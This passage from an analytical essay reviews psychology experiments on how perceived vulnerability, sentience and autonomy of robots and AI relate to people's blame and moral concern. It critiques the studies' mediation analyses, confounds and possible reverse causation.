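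A confidence interval for the direct effect could distinguish these possibilities, but PsyPost gives no intervals or coefficients. Its summary supports the claim that vulnerability ratings statistically accounted for much of the effect, but doesn't include enough information to estimate how much.

The experiment also compared both the feeling robot and the planning robot with the mechanical one, so it had more than one effect to mediate, each with its own path a. Perceived vulnerability could account for all of the first effect but only half of the second. Describing the results as "fully mediated" would hide this difference, and vulnerability is a less obvious explanation for the planning robot's effect.

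If a model includes both perceived vulnerability and perceived capacity to consent as mediators, its estimate for vulnerability compares people who consider the robot equally capable of consent. This guards against mistaking the influence of consent for that of vulnerability. But a robot may seem vulnerable because it can't refuse, and holding consent constant would then remove part of the vulnerability that the researchers want to study.

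### What the random order allows

Participants in the first experiment answered the measures in random order, so about half of them judged the culprit before rating the robot's vulnerability, the supposed cause of that judgment. Blaming the culprit heavily may have raised their vulnerability ratings, since Wieringa and colleagues cite evidence that judging an act morally wrong can change how people perceive the victim.

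Randomizing the order doesn't remove this influence, which can also distort path a, the effect of the description on perceived vulnerability. If people assign more blame when the robot can feel, and blame then raises the vulnerability rating, the rating will rise more for the robot that can feel. The estimates of both a and b would then be too large among the people who judged the culprit first.

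Because the questions came in random order, *a* and the total effect can each be estimated using only people's first answers. The estimate of *a* comes from people who rated vulnerability before seeing the blame question, and the estimate of the total effect comes from everyone else. If both effects stayed about the same size as when all answers are used, answering one question wouldn't explain the results of the other. But this analysis can't estimate *b*, which requires both answers from the same person, because one of them always comes second.

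### Function and payment

The third experiment varied the robot's purpose rather than its mental capacities. Its 532 participants read about either a social robot or a sex robot, and they assigned less blame and punishment when the victim was the sex robot. Perceived vulnerability can explain this result only if a robot's purpose affects how easily people think it can be hurt. That is possible, since researchers have found that a robot's social value increases how much emotional experience people attribute to it. But participants may also have thought that the assault on the sex robot was closer to its intended use, and therefore less of a violation. PsyPost reports the difference in blame but no mediation result, so the experiment shows that a robot's purpose affects blame but doesn't establish why.

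In the fourth experiment, 393 people judged an assault on either a human sex worker or a sex robot by an attacker who either had or hadn't paid for sex. They judged the assault more harshly when the attacker hadn't paid, and generally more harshly when the victim was human. Payment made a larger difference when the victim was a robot.

Payment is a useful test of the vulnerability hypothesis because it doesn't change how easily the robot can be hurt. If payment reduced blame without reducing perceived vulnerability, people must have been responding to something else, perhaps a belief that the buyer had acquired a right over the robot. Participants rated vulnerability, capacity to consent and mind in general, so this can be checked. If the vulnerability ratings did fall, a fact about the culprit would have changed how vulnerable participants thought the victim was.

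The effect of payment may look larger for robots only because the blame scale has a ceiling. If participants already assigned nearly the maximum blame to anyone who assaulted a human, payment could barely change those ratings, even if people thought about payment in the same way for both kinds of victim.

The researchers acknowledge that participants may not have taken the imaginary robots as seriously as they would real ones. This could affect the vulnerability ratings in particular, because a participant might rate a sex robot described as having feelings as vulnerable within the story while doubting that any real robot could be.

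### Robots that die in radioactive mines

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, tested the chain from the opposite direction by describing a harmful use for a robot. They define speciesism as giving beings different moral worth because of their species, and they argue that people extend it to robots. Most of their six experiments concern people's comfort with imaginary robots that are indistinguishable from humans. In one, participants saw the same photograph of a woman in a pharmacy, labeled as either a human employee or a robot. On a ten-point scale of having consciousness and a soul, they gave the human an average of 8.60 and the robot 1.68.

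The preregistered sixth experiment measured moral concern. All participants read that humans had created a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from themselves, and watched a video in which an AI-generated avatar introduced itself as such a robot. One group learned nothing about the robot's use or death. Another read that its components wear out over time until it dies. A third read that the robots work in places too hazardous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damages them and kills them prematurely. The researchers included the second group to check whether any mention of a robot's death would have the same effect as reading about the hazardous work.

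Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how well the robot could comprehend harm and how wrong it would be to mistreat it. The table shows the average ratings and the indirect effects with their 95% confidence intervals. The share in the last column is each group's indirect effect divided by the difference in moral concern between that group and the mining group.

| Description | Capacity to comprehend harm | Moral concern | Difference in concern from the mines | Indirect effect | Share |
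|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 47.21 | 51.14 | 15.82 | 4.17 (0.61 to 7.77) | 26% |
| Wearing out | 48.58 | 49.49 | 14.17 | 4.96 (1.47 to 8.49) | 35% |
| Dying in mines | 40.05 | 35.32 | | | |

The neutral and wearing-out groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the mere thought of a robot dying doesn't explain the results. The mining robots were rated lower on both measures, but the difference in moral concern was about twice as large as the difference in perceived capacity. In the mediation model, perceived capacity accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the difference in moral concern. These shares are imprecise. If the total differences are taken as fixed, the confidence intervals run from 4% to 49% in the comparison with the neutral robot, and from 10% to 60% in the comparison with the robot that wears out.

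Path b can be calculated from the same figures. Dividing 4.17 by the 7.16-point fall in perceived capacity gives 0.58, as does dividing 4.96 by the 8.53-point fall in the other comparison. So among people who read the same description, one extra point of perceived capacity went with about 0.58 more points of moral concern. For perceived capacity to explain the whole fall in concern, b would have to be between 1.7 and 2.2.

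Random error in measuring the mediator makes its share look too small, but this can't account for most of the gap. People answered the three capacity questions very consistently (Cronbach's alpha = 0.89), and using that figure to correct for random error raises the shares to only about 30% and 39%.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people see the mining robots as unable to comprehend harm, and that this reduces moral concern for them. By their own figures, this accounts for less than half of the reduction. A participant could believe that the robot understands what the radiation is doing to it and still accept its death because a human miner would otherwise be in its place. The scenario encourages this reasoning because it describes the mines as too hazardous for humans. It also describes the robot's death as inevitable, although one of the moral statements is about letting a robot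 die when its death is avoidable.

### What the questions measured

The three statements about capacity were that the robot would comprehend the existential significance of wear and tear in its body, understand when it was being harmed, and contemplate its own existence and well-being. They measure the understanding of harm, which is only one meaning of "vulnerable". They don't measure how easily the robot can be harmed, and a robot that understood harm perfectly could still be almost indestructible.

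This matters because the mines plausibly increase vulnerability in other ways. A robot dying of radiation seems physically fragile, and an employer who sends it into the mine does little to protect it. If De Freitas and colleagues had simply asked how vulnerable the robots were, the mining robots might have received the highest vulnerability ratings and the lowest moral concern, which would have been a case of suppression.

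The third statement also differs somewhat from the other two. In a preliminary study, 98 people rated how tangible various qualities were. They rated contemplating one's own existence as intangible, like consciousness and a soul, but did not rate understanding harm or bodily wear that way. Someone who thinks that no machine could ever be conscious may reject the third statement whatever job the robot does, and may also have little moral concern for robots in general. That would make b positive even if the mediator did not influence the judgment.

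The moral statements also overlap with the capacity statements. Participants rated their agreement that it would be wrong to force the robot into decisions against its will, to harm it intentionally when avoidable, to let it die when avoidable, or to exploit it for personal gain. It is hard to agree with the first of these without granting that the robot has a will. In addition, all seven statements appeared on the same page, and agreement always indicated more perceived mind or more moral concern. People who tend to agree with statements in general would therefore score high on both measures.

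The published effect sizes imply that the two measures correlate at about 0.59 within each condition. By the formula of Imai and colleagues, the indirect effect would disappear if a common influence made the error terms of the two regressions correlate at ρ = 0.59. A ρ of 0.3 would reduce the indirect effect in the neutral comparison from 4.17 to about 2.4 points, which is 15% of the fall in moral concern. A response habit or general attitude to machines wouldn't have to be especially strong to produce a correlation of that size between answers on the same page.

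De Freitas and colleagues used better designs for other outcomes. In their fifth experiment, they measured participants' attitudes to robots two days before the main survey, with statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". With the same measure in the mining experiment, they could have compared people with similar attitudes. Researchers could also adjust for broader moral dispositions. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a study of robot abuse, draws on moral foundations theory, in which one foundation is an intolerance of suffering and brutality. This intolerance is a trait of the observer, not an impression of the robot, so it would serve as a background variable rather than the mediator.

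Their fourth experiment comes closer to testing the second half of the causal chain. They showed 200 people one of two videos, in which a professor argued that robots could or couldn't have conscious minds, and then asked them to write about why the arguments were likely to be true. Belief in the possibility of conscious robots averaged 6.36 out of 10 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. Comfort with shopping in a store staffed by robots averaged 5.11 after the first video and 3.88 after the second. Because the videos were randomly assigned, general sympathy for robots can't explain the difference in comfort. But comfort with robot staff isn't the same as moral concern, so a useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with the moral statements and with videos about whether robots can understand harm. That would test the link that the mining experiment only measured.

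### The people who failed the check

The mining experiment recruited 600 people but analyzed only 519. The other 81 were excluded because they failed a comprehension check about which scenario they had read, which they took after random assignment and after giving their ratings. Excluding people at this stage can undo the balance between groups. For example, if the mining story upset some sympathetic readers so much that they rushed through the rest of the survey, more of them would fail the check. The remaining mining group would then be less sympathetic on average than the original group.

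The reported tests imply that each group had about 170 people after the exclusions, which suggests that the losses were fairly even. Suppose each group started with 200 people and lost 27. By a rough calculation, the excluded people would need to have rated the mining robots about 101 points higher than the neutral ones to cancel the fall in moral concern between the neutral and mining groups. The scale had only 100 points, so the exclusions can't have produced the whole difference.

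The fall in perceived capacity is less certain. If the excluded people had rated the mining robots only five points higher than the neutral ones, the difference between those two groups would probably no longer be significant. There is therefore good evidence that the mining story reduced moral concern, weaker evidence that it reduced the perceived capacity to comprehend harm, and still weaker evidence that the drop in perceived capacity caused part of the drop in moral concern.

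### Denying minds to animals

De Freitas and colleagues explain the mining result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions or beliefs conflict. Someone who benefits from a robot's labor, and who would feel bad about hurting a being that understands what is happening to it, can reduce the discomfort through motivated denial, by deciding that the robot doesn't understand.

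The model comes from research on meat. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, asked how people can enjoy eating meat while being reluctant to harm things that have minds. Their first study found that people attribute fewer mental capacities to animals they consider appropriate to eat. That result alone could mean that people choose to eat animals with simpler minds. In the second study, reminding meat eaters of the link between meat and animal suffering motivated them to deny minds to food animals.

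The third study gives the strongest evidence about the direction of influence. Expecting to eat meat immediately made participants attribute less mind to animals. That expectation is not evidence about what a cow can feel, so the participants' own situation must have changed their perception. *Don't mind meat?* also reports that denying mind to animals reduced the negative feelings associated with dissonance, as one would expect if the purpose of the denial is to relieve discomfort.

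De Freitas and colleagues adapted their three capacity statements from another animal experiment, reported in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011). Participants read about an animal in a distant country. The researchers separately varied whether people there considered it food, whether it was killed, and whether humans were responsible for its death. Classifying the animal as food was enough to lower its perceived capacity to suffer, which in turn reduced moral concern for it. Killing and human responsibility didn't have this effect.

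The hazardous-work version of the mining experiment introduces a job, physical damage, an early death and a benefit to humans all at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. If people judge robots as they judged the animals in the food experiment, the job alone might reduce the robots' perceived capacity, even in a safe mine. A version in which robots worked in safe mines would show whether the danger has an additional effect.

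An earlier experiment on meat suggests that people's moral judgment of an animal can also affect how much mind they see in it. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked about animals. Eating the beef reduced the obligation people felt to show moral concern for animals and the moral status they gave a cow. It only indirectly reduced the mental states they attributed to the cow. This fits a path from moral status to perceived mind, whereas Bratanova and colleagues propose one from perceived suffering to moral concern. The two experiments used different manipulations, so both paths may be real.

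Motivated denial is difficult to fit into a model with three variables because moral concern comes both before and after the denial. A reader first senses that sending a humanlike robot to die might be wrong, and this discomfort motivates them to deny that the robot understands harm. The denial then reduces the concern they report a minute later. In the mining experiment, the researchers measured only the final concern, so a simple regression with perceived capacity as the mediator would omit the moral reaction that led to the denial.

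Denial in the mining experiment may not have been motivated. De Freitas and colleagues report no measure of discomfort for that experiment, and their participants had less at stake than people who were about to eat meat. Participants may also have inferred that a company building robots for radioactive mines has little reason to give them a rich inner life. They could then have doubted that these robots understand harm, despite the claim that the robots are mentally indistinguishable from humans, and given low capacity ratings without needing an excuse.

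Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling participants that all the robots are the same model and that a lottery sends some to mines and others to hotels. A robot's job would then be no evidence about its mind. If participants still thought the mining robots understood less, inference about design couldn't explain it. Researchers could also vary whether participants benefit from the mine, for instance through cheaper electricity. Motivated denial predicts a larger fall in perceived capacity among those who benefit.

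### Information about a robot and a use for it

Perceived vulnerability and moral concern moved together in both the sex-robot and mining experiments. In the sex-robot experiment, descriptions that gave a robot a richer mind made it seem more vulnerable and increased condemnation. In the mining experiment, a deadly job made robots seem less able to comprehend harm and decreased moral concern. We would expect this pattern if perceived vulnerability causes moral concern, but also if a single attitude towards the robot produces both ratings.

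But perceived vulnerability has a different role in each case. A person who reads that a sex robot has feelings has a reason to think an assault could hurt it, and may judge the assault wrong for that reason. The mining story, at least on its face, gives readers no such information about the robot's mind. If they deny the robot's capacities to excuse using it, their perception of its vulnerability is partly a product of the moral problem, and correcting that perception might not restore much concern. They could still argue that the robots are saving human lives, which already seems a plausible source of the larger direct effect.

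The third sex-robot experiment changed the robot's function, much as classifying an animal as food does, and the sexual function reduced moral concern. If it also reduced perceived vulnerability, even though the text gave both robots the same mental capacities, the result would resemble the way people deny that the animals they eat have minds. If perceived vulnerability stayed the same, people would be treating the robot's purpose as morally relevant in itself. The difference in blame that PsyPost reports is compatible with both outcomes.

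The mining result also seems to conflict with the harm-made mind, in which deliberate harm makes people see *more* mind in a robot. This may be because nobody in the mining story wants to hurt the robots. Radiation harms them, and their employers accept the damage as part of the work. Readers may be inclined to see less mind in a victim when they see a reason to excuse the harm, and more when they see a cruel culprit.

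## Experiments in which the harm comes first

If cruelty towards a robot makes the robot seem easier to hurt, perceived vulnerability may partly result from moral condemnation as well as cause it.

### How a wrong acquires a victim

Dyadic completion builds on the moral template, which Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) reduce to an agent's intention and a patient's pain. Suppose a woman reads that a man stabs a robot because he envies its inventor. She recognizes that he means to do damage, so she sees him as the agent. The template also includes someone who suffers, and the robot is the obvious candidate. She therefore credits the robot with some capacity for pain, though she might have denied it that capacity before reading the story. She may then grant it other mental capacities too, because anything that can feel pain presumably has a mind.

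In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) tested this idea with victims that ordinarily seem to have little or no mind. Live Science describes three of their stories: a corrupt nurse starves a patient in a permanent vegetative state, a caretaker stabs a robot, and a mortician violates a corpse. In four experiments, participants attributed more mind to such victims than to the same entities unharmed. Perceived pain mediated the increase. Wieringa and colleagues put the smallest reported effect at 0.38 standard deviations.

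The corpse is the most informative victim because a mortician's crime gives readers no reason to think the dead have feelings. In the robot's case, a reader who isn't sure whether robots feel pain might take the caretaker's attack as evidence that this one does, since there is little point in tormenting something that can't suffer. Ward and colleagues call the attribution an intuitive error, in which people assume that apparent moral harm must have happened to someone.

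The effect reverses when the victim plainly has a mind. In *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*, Gannon describes a fifth experiment, in which participants read about a woman called Sharon. Those who read that her boss physically abused her thought she was less aware and less able to feel pain than those who read about no abuse. Sharon's ratings presumably started near the top of the scale, which could have stopped them from rising but can't explain why they fell. Ward and colleagues interpret the fall as dehumanization, the denial of human qualities to a person.

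In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, Ward summarizes the findings as "Minds don't create morality, morality creates minds." This is too strong, because Sharon's case shows that the effect of a wrong depends on how much mind the victim seemed to have beforehand.

These experiments also vary more than how strongly readers condemn the act. When a caretaker stabs a robot instead of looking after it, he behaves badly, but the robot is also damaged and the story draws attention to its sensors. Any of these could raise ratings of the robot's capacity for pain. Comparing deliberate with accidental harm better tests whether the wrongdoing itself matters, because the damage can be the same in both stories. According to Wieringa and colleagues, Ward's experiments found that accidental harm didn't have the same effect. This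 suggests that the culprit's intention matters, although readers may also infer from an intentional attack that the attacker thinks his victim can be hurt.

### A burn, a taser and a flower

In 2018, Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster looked for the same effect by showing participants pictures of injured faces, some altered to look robotic. They again found that visible harm increased mind perception. Both perceived pain and participants' empathy appeared to mediate the effect.

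Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, then varied injury and intention independently. Each of their 253 participants saw one of eight computer-generated images of a human or robotic avatar. The avatar appeared with or without a burn on its face, and a hand either pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower. The avatars had the same neutral expression in every version.

The burn made the avatars seem more capable of pain. On a seven-point scale, the robot's average pain rating rose from 2.19 to 2.77 when it faced the taser and from 1.93 to 2.45 when it faced the flower. Across both kinds of avatar, and leaving aside variance due to the other manipulations, the burn accounted for about 4% of the variance in pain ratings and 3% in ratings of mind. Wieringa and colleagues describe the effects in both picture studies as much smaller than those in Ward's experiments.

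Whether the hand held a taser or a flower affected moral judgments but made no significant difference to perceived pain or mind. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), participants on average rated the gesture towards the human 2.29 with the taser and 5.07 with the flower. For the robot, the averages were 3.63 with the taser and 4.35 with the flower. The burn had no significant effect on these judgments.

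The burn changed perceived pain without clearly changing the moral judgment, and the taser did the opposite. The taser result fits poorly with the idea that condemnation makes a victim seem more sensitive. The human avatar's average pain rating was about 5.1 whether it faced the taser or the flower, although participants saw a large moral difference between the two acts. However, the human may be the wrong test case, since Sharon's victimization lowered her ratings. The robot is a more suitable case but a weaker test, because participants saw only a small moral difference between threatening it and giving it a flower.

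Küster and Swiderska also point out that a kind act, like a cruel one, has a recipient. The flower might therefore have prompted dyadic completion too, and the experiment had no image with an empty hand for comparison. The effect of the burn has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve morality. Burned skin looks painful, so viewers may take it as evidence that whatever is underneath can feel pain.

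### George, stabbed or oiled

Wieringa and colleagues returned to written stories and closely repeated Ward's robot experiment. They suspected its effect was large partly because Ward's robot could detect and express emotions. They used that robot as the emotional George and wrote an unemotional version for comparison.

The two preregistered experiments had final samples of 429 and 677 participants. Half of the participants read that Dr. Richardson stabs George, a robot, and the other half read that he re-oils George's circuits. In the first experiment, Richardson stabs George because he envies George's creator, so a reader could regard the creator as the real victim. In the second, Richardson is the creator. He has grown bored with the upkeep George needs, and he knows that he is harming the robot.

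Participants rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Experiment and robot | Richardson stabs George | Richardson oils George | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, emotional | 2.95 | 2.61 | 0.34 |
| 1, unemotional | 2.09 | 1.84 | 0.25 |
| 2, emotional | 2.73 | 2.14 | 0.59 |
| 2, unemotional | 1.57 | 1.34 | 0.23 |

The stabbing raised perceived pain significantly in both experiments, but it accounted for only 1% and 2% of the variance. All the averages were well below the midpoint of 4. The stabbing mainly reduced the number of people who strongly disagreed that George could feel pain, and those who merely disagreed still didn't believe that the scalpel hurt him. The effect wasn't significantly larger for the emotional George.

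The story in the second experiment indicated that Richardson knew his actions were harmful to the robot, which gives readers a reason to think that George can be harmed. Some of the increase in ratings could therefore come from readers believing the story rather than completing a moral template.

Among readers whose George received only oil, the emotional description raised perceived pain by 0.77 points in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. Richardson had done nothing wrong in this version, so condemnation can't have produced the difference. Reverse causation therefore doesn't explain the first step in the chain, from the description to perceived vulnerability, at least when "vulnerable" means able to feel pain.

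The second arrow looks much weaker. Participants also rated Richardson's behavior from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), mainly so the researchers could check that the stabbing seemed wrong. It did, averaging 2.33 and 2.72 in the two experiments, against 5.14 and 5.15 for the oiling. But Wieringa and colleagues found no significant evidence that George's emotions made the stabbing seem worse (p = 0.079 and 0.082 for the relevant interactions).

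Both results narrowly missed statistical significance, and the averages differed in the expected direction both times, so a small effect is plausible. A rough calculation from the published tests suggests that the emotional description made the stabbing seem about 0.1 to 0.3 points worse. It also raised perceived pain by 0.86 and 1.16 points among people who read about the stabbing. Even if perceived pain produced the whole moral difference, each extra point of perceived pain would have added only about 0.1 to 0.3 points of condemnation.

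Readers may have condemned Richardson largely for what the stabbing revealed about his character. Wieringa and colleagues had participants rate how prosocial he was in general, for example whether he tries to help others. He seemed much less prosocial when he stabbed George than when he oiled him, a difference that accounted for 36% of the variance in the ratings in the first experiment and 22% in the second. When he stabbed George, whether George had emotions made no significant difference to the ratings. A man who stabs a robot with a scalpel out of envy can seem cruel even to someone who is sure the robot feels nothing.

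George's emotions did matter when Richardson took care of him in the second experiment. Richardson's prosociality rating averaged 3.40 on a five-point scale when he oiled the emotional George and 3.06 when he oiled the unemotional one. Participants seem to have given Richardson more credit for kindness when George was described as emotional, but not more blame for cruelty. Wieringa and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and it didn't appear in the first experiment, so it needs replication.

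### More pain but no more mind

Wieringa and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, with mind perception rather than moral concern as the outcome. They tested whether harm makes George seem to have more of a mind in general, and whether perceived pain explains the increase. They measured mind as the average of 18 ratings of capacities other than pain, such as fear and planning.

In the second experiment, the stabbing raised perceived pain by about 0.41 points on average across the two Georges. Each additional point of perceived pain was associated with about 0.49 more points of perceived mind. Multiplying these figures gives an indirect effect, through perceived pain, of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). But a direct effect of −0.21 (−0.33 to −0.09) cancelled the indirect one, so the stabbing barely changed perceived mind overall (total effect −0.01, −0.17 to 0.15). The first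 experiment showed the same pattern, with an indirect effect of 0.13, a direct effect of −0.18 and a total effect of −0.05.

Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people may both anthropomorphize and dehumanize a robot when someone harms it. They offer three explanations for the dehumanizing. People may deny the robot a mind to justify the harm, much as meat eaters do with animals. They may automatically sense a victim, then remind themselves on reflection that the robot is only a machine. Or they may find an emotional robot eerie, and denying its mind may make it less so.

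The explanation based on reflection has some independent support. In earlier research that Wieringa and colleagues cite, people saw fewer victims in seemingly harmless wrongs when they had time to think than when they had to answer quickly. Participants in the George experiments had plenty of time. Wieringa and colleagues say they can't settle the question with their data, and suggest experiments that either suppress or encourage reflection.

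The negative effect could, however, be a statistical artifact. People who credit a robot with pain also tend to credit it with fear and joy, perhaps because they readily attribute mental capacities to machines in general. If the stabbing made George seem more capable of pain but left his other perceived capacities unchanged, this correlation alone would produce the negative effect, even if nobody had dehumanized him.

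The averages in the second experiment slightly support real dehumanization. The stabbing lowered perceived mind by 0.19 points for the emotional George and raised it by 0.17 for the unemotional one, which resembles the contrast between Sharon and the corpse. By a rough calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the first experiment found no such contrast (the changes were −0.06 and 0.00), so the second experiment's result may well be a coincidence.

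There is still evidence for reverse causation. Perceived pain rose in both experiments, and it is much closer to vulnerability than an average that includes memory and planning.

### Repairing a broken robot

If people complete a moral dyad when they see an act as wrong, they might also do so when they see one as good. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa tested this with 129 participants in Japan, whose median age was 20. Participants imagined that a relative's humanlike housework robot had broken down. Depending on the version, either the participant or the relative then repaired the robot or just moved it into the next room.

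The researchers expected help to increase the robot's perceived capacity for pleasure, just as harm increases its perceived capacity for pain. Help had this effect when participants imagined repairing HK-12 themselves (p = .004), but not when they imagined watching the relative repair it (p = .87). Even among those who imagined doing the repair, the effect on the robot's perceived capacity for experience as a whole was weaker and only marginally significant (p = .087).

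This limits the comparison with the harm-made mind. Ward's participants and George's readers were observers too, yet they attributed more pain to the robot. Observing help did not lead people to attribute more pleasure to HK-12. Observers may see a victim in harm more readily than they see a beneficiary in help, or 129 people in four groups may have been too few to detect a small effect on observers.

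Tanibe and colleagues then looked at the path from perceived mind to moral concern. Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 agreed more strongly that it deserved moral rights, such as protection from harm. They were also more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked. Perceived pleasure "completely mediated" both effects. The confidence intervals for the indirect effects were 0.09 to 0.66 for moral rights and 0.10 to 0.86 for reluctance to throw it away.

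But helping the robot didn't make people significantly more reluctant to hit it with a bat. If seeing HK-12 as able to feel leads people to protect it, they should also be more reluctant to hit it. They may instead have been reluctant to throw it away because they didn't want their repair work to go to waste. This would explain why the repair affected their willingness to throw the robot away but not to hit it, although it doesn't explain the higher ratings for moral rights.

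The experiment also gives an example of a common cause of both the mediator and the outcome. Before reading about HK-12, participants completed a questionnaire on psychopathic traits such as callousness. Those with higher scores attributed less pleasure to the robot and gave it fewer moral rights. Tanibe and colleagues adjusted for this trait when they tested the effects of helping, but they don't mention doing so in the mediation analysis, so the indirect effects they report may be too large.

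### How strong is the reverse path?

The George experiments allow a rough estimate of how much condemnation could raise perceived pain. The stabbing made Richardson's behavior seem 2.81 points more wrong than the oiling did in the first experiment, and 2.43 points more wrong in the second. It also raised perceived pain by about 0.30 and 0.41 points, respectively. If condemnation caused all of this increase, each extra point of condemnation added between 0.1 and 0.2 points of perceived pain.

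This could be an overestimate, because some of the increase may come from the mention of damaged sensors or of Richardson's knowledge that he was doing harm. It could also be an underestimate if some readers denied George's pain to make the story less uncomfortable, or if small changes in opinion don't show up on a scale where most people choose 1 or 2.

A reverse path of this size couldn't by itself produce the strong associations in mediation studies. In the mining experiment, each extra point of perceived capacity to comprehend harm went with about 0.58 extra points of moral concern. For moral concern alone to produce that association, each extra point of concern would have to raise perceived capacity by about 0.6 points, at least three times the estimate from George. The comparison is loose because the robots and questions were different, but it suggests that most of the association comes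 from either the forward path or a general attitude that affects both ratings.

The harm-made mind is compatible with a forward path, because both can operate at once in Schein and Gray's loop. Adding one term to the mediation model describes this loop:

M = aX + dY + u

Y = c′X + bM + v

X is again the description, and b is the effect of perceived vulnerability (M) on condemnation (Y). The new coefficient, d, is the effect of condemnation on perceived vulnerability. The terms u and v are differences between readers, and each directly affects only one rating. The baselines are left out.

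An ordinary regression of condemnation on vulnerability, among readers of the same description, doesn't recover b. If u and v are independent and equally variable, its slope is:

(b + d) / (1 + d²)

If the forward effect is 0.40 and the reverse effect is 0.15, a value within the range estimated from George, the slope is 0.54. A researcher who treated that slope as the forward effect would overestimate it by about a third. If the forward effect were zero, the slope would still be 0.15, and a large enough study would find a significant indirect effect. The loop therefore makes mediation results less trustworthy even when the forward effect is real.

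Data on timing could help to separate the two directions. The George experiments can't do this, because all the questions came after the stabbing. A better experiment would ask participants to rate George's vulnerability before they knew that anyone would harm him, so that condemnation of the stabbing couldn't affect the rating. Some randomly chosen participants should skip this question, so that researchers can check whether answering it changes later answers.

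The story could then continue with everyone learning that George's sensors have scalpel wounds and rating his vulnerability again. Next, a random half would learn that Richardson stabbed him on purpose, and the rest that Richardson's hand slipped. Since the damage is identical, a larger rise in perceived vulnerability in the first group would have been caused by the deliberate wrongdoing. In a separate test of the forward path, everyone would read about the deliberate stabbing and judge it, then be told at random that George's sensors can or cannot produce pain. If their condemnation then changed, that would be evidence that perceived vulnerability affects moral judgment.

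Ratings a minute apart might still miss the loop, since Schein and Gray expect the two impressions to adjust to each other almost at once. Researchers would need some participants to answer within a second or two of learning that Richardson acted on purpose, and others to answer after longer delays. If condemnation rose in the fastest answers and perceived pain rose only in the slower ones, that would suggest people condemn first and find a victim afterwards. If both had already risen in the fastest answers, the order would remain unknown, and researchers would have to rely on the randomized revelations to estimate how each impression affects the other.

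## Experiments that change what an artificial agent is said to feel

Researchers have come fairly close to randomly revealing whether an artificial agent has feelings by telling some people that it does and others that it doesn't. Because the descriptions are randomly assigned, neither readers' existing compassion nor their earlier condemnation of harming the agent can explain a systematic difference between the groups.

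But readers may not believe the descriptions, or may infer something the text doesn't state. So any conclusion about vulnerability from these experiments depends on what else the descriptions changed.

### An assistant that enjoys the breeze

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments, with a total of 2,702 American adults, about a fictional artificial assistant called Corion. They wanted to separate sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. The sentient Corion had moods ranging from mild irritation to intense excitement, and had recently felt intense pleasure from a cool breeze. The insentient Corion felt nothing when the breeze came in. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the room cooled and stopped its calculations to read about wind,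 whereas the non-autonomous one stayed off until someone needed a new calculation.

Every participant then read that Corion's boss held it responsible for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop. Participants rated Corion's mind before answering two moral questionnaires. One covered acceptable treatment, with statements such as "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong", and the other covered whether considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs.

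Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 combined the descriptions into four versions of Corion. The table shows how much each description raised moral concern, in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Sentience: treatment | Sentience: fairness | Autonomy: treatment | Autonomy: fairness |
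|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | | | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.24 | 0.26 | | |
| 3 | 741 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

All these effects are positive, and all are statistically significant except those of sentience on treatment in Experiment 2 (p = .054) and autonomy on fairness in Experiment 3 (p = .060). Telling people that an AI can feel therefore raises moral concern, but only modestly.

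In Experiment 2, the sentience text also raised Corion's perceived autonomy by about 37 points on a 100-point scale (1.64 standard deviations), although it contained no information about autonomy. People in a pilot study had listed free will among the capacities they associated with sentience, so many readers may have assumed that a sentient assistant also has a will of its own. Experiment 2 alone therefore can't show whether people cared about Corion's feelings or about the will they thought came with them.

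In Experiment 2, describing Corion as sentient increased the perceived threat of AI to people by 0.32 standard deviations. The effect disappeared in Experiments 3 and 4, where every reader also learned whether Corion was autonomous. Autonomy increased perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers in Experiment 2 had imagined an autonomous Corion and found that threatening. They also consider that the effect may have disappeared because news about AI changed after the release of ChatGPT.

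On the treatment questionnaire, the effect on moral concern was at least as large when the text specified whether Corion was autonomous as when it didn't, so assumptions about its autonomy can't explain most of the effect.

### Sentience against autonomy

Pauketat and colleagues pooled 42 effects from the four experiments and found an average of 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages cover all seven outcomes, including perceived threat, support for banning advanced AI, and several ratings of Corion's mind, so they are not a comparison of how much each capacity matters morally. The ratings of mind changed far more than the other outcomes, partly because some of them only checked whether people had taken in the description.

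For moral concern alone, the gap is much smaller. The figures in the table average about 0.28 for sentience and 0.22 for autonomy when larger experiments are given more weight. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Experiment 4 also shows that either capacity alone was enough to raise moral concern for Corion. Concern was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and it wasn't significantly higher when Corion had both than when it had just one. By a rough calculation from the published tests, sentience raised the treatment ratings by 0.43 standard deviations when Corion lacked autonomy, and autonomy raised them by 0.40 when Corion lacked sentience.

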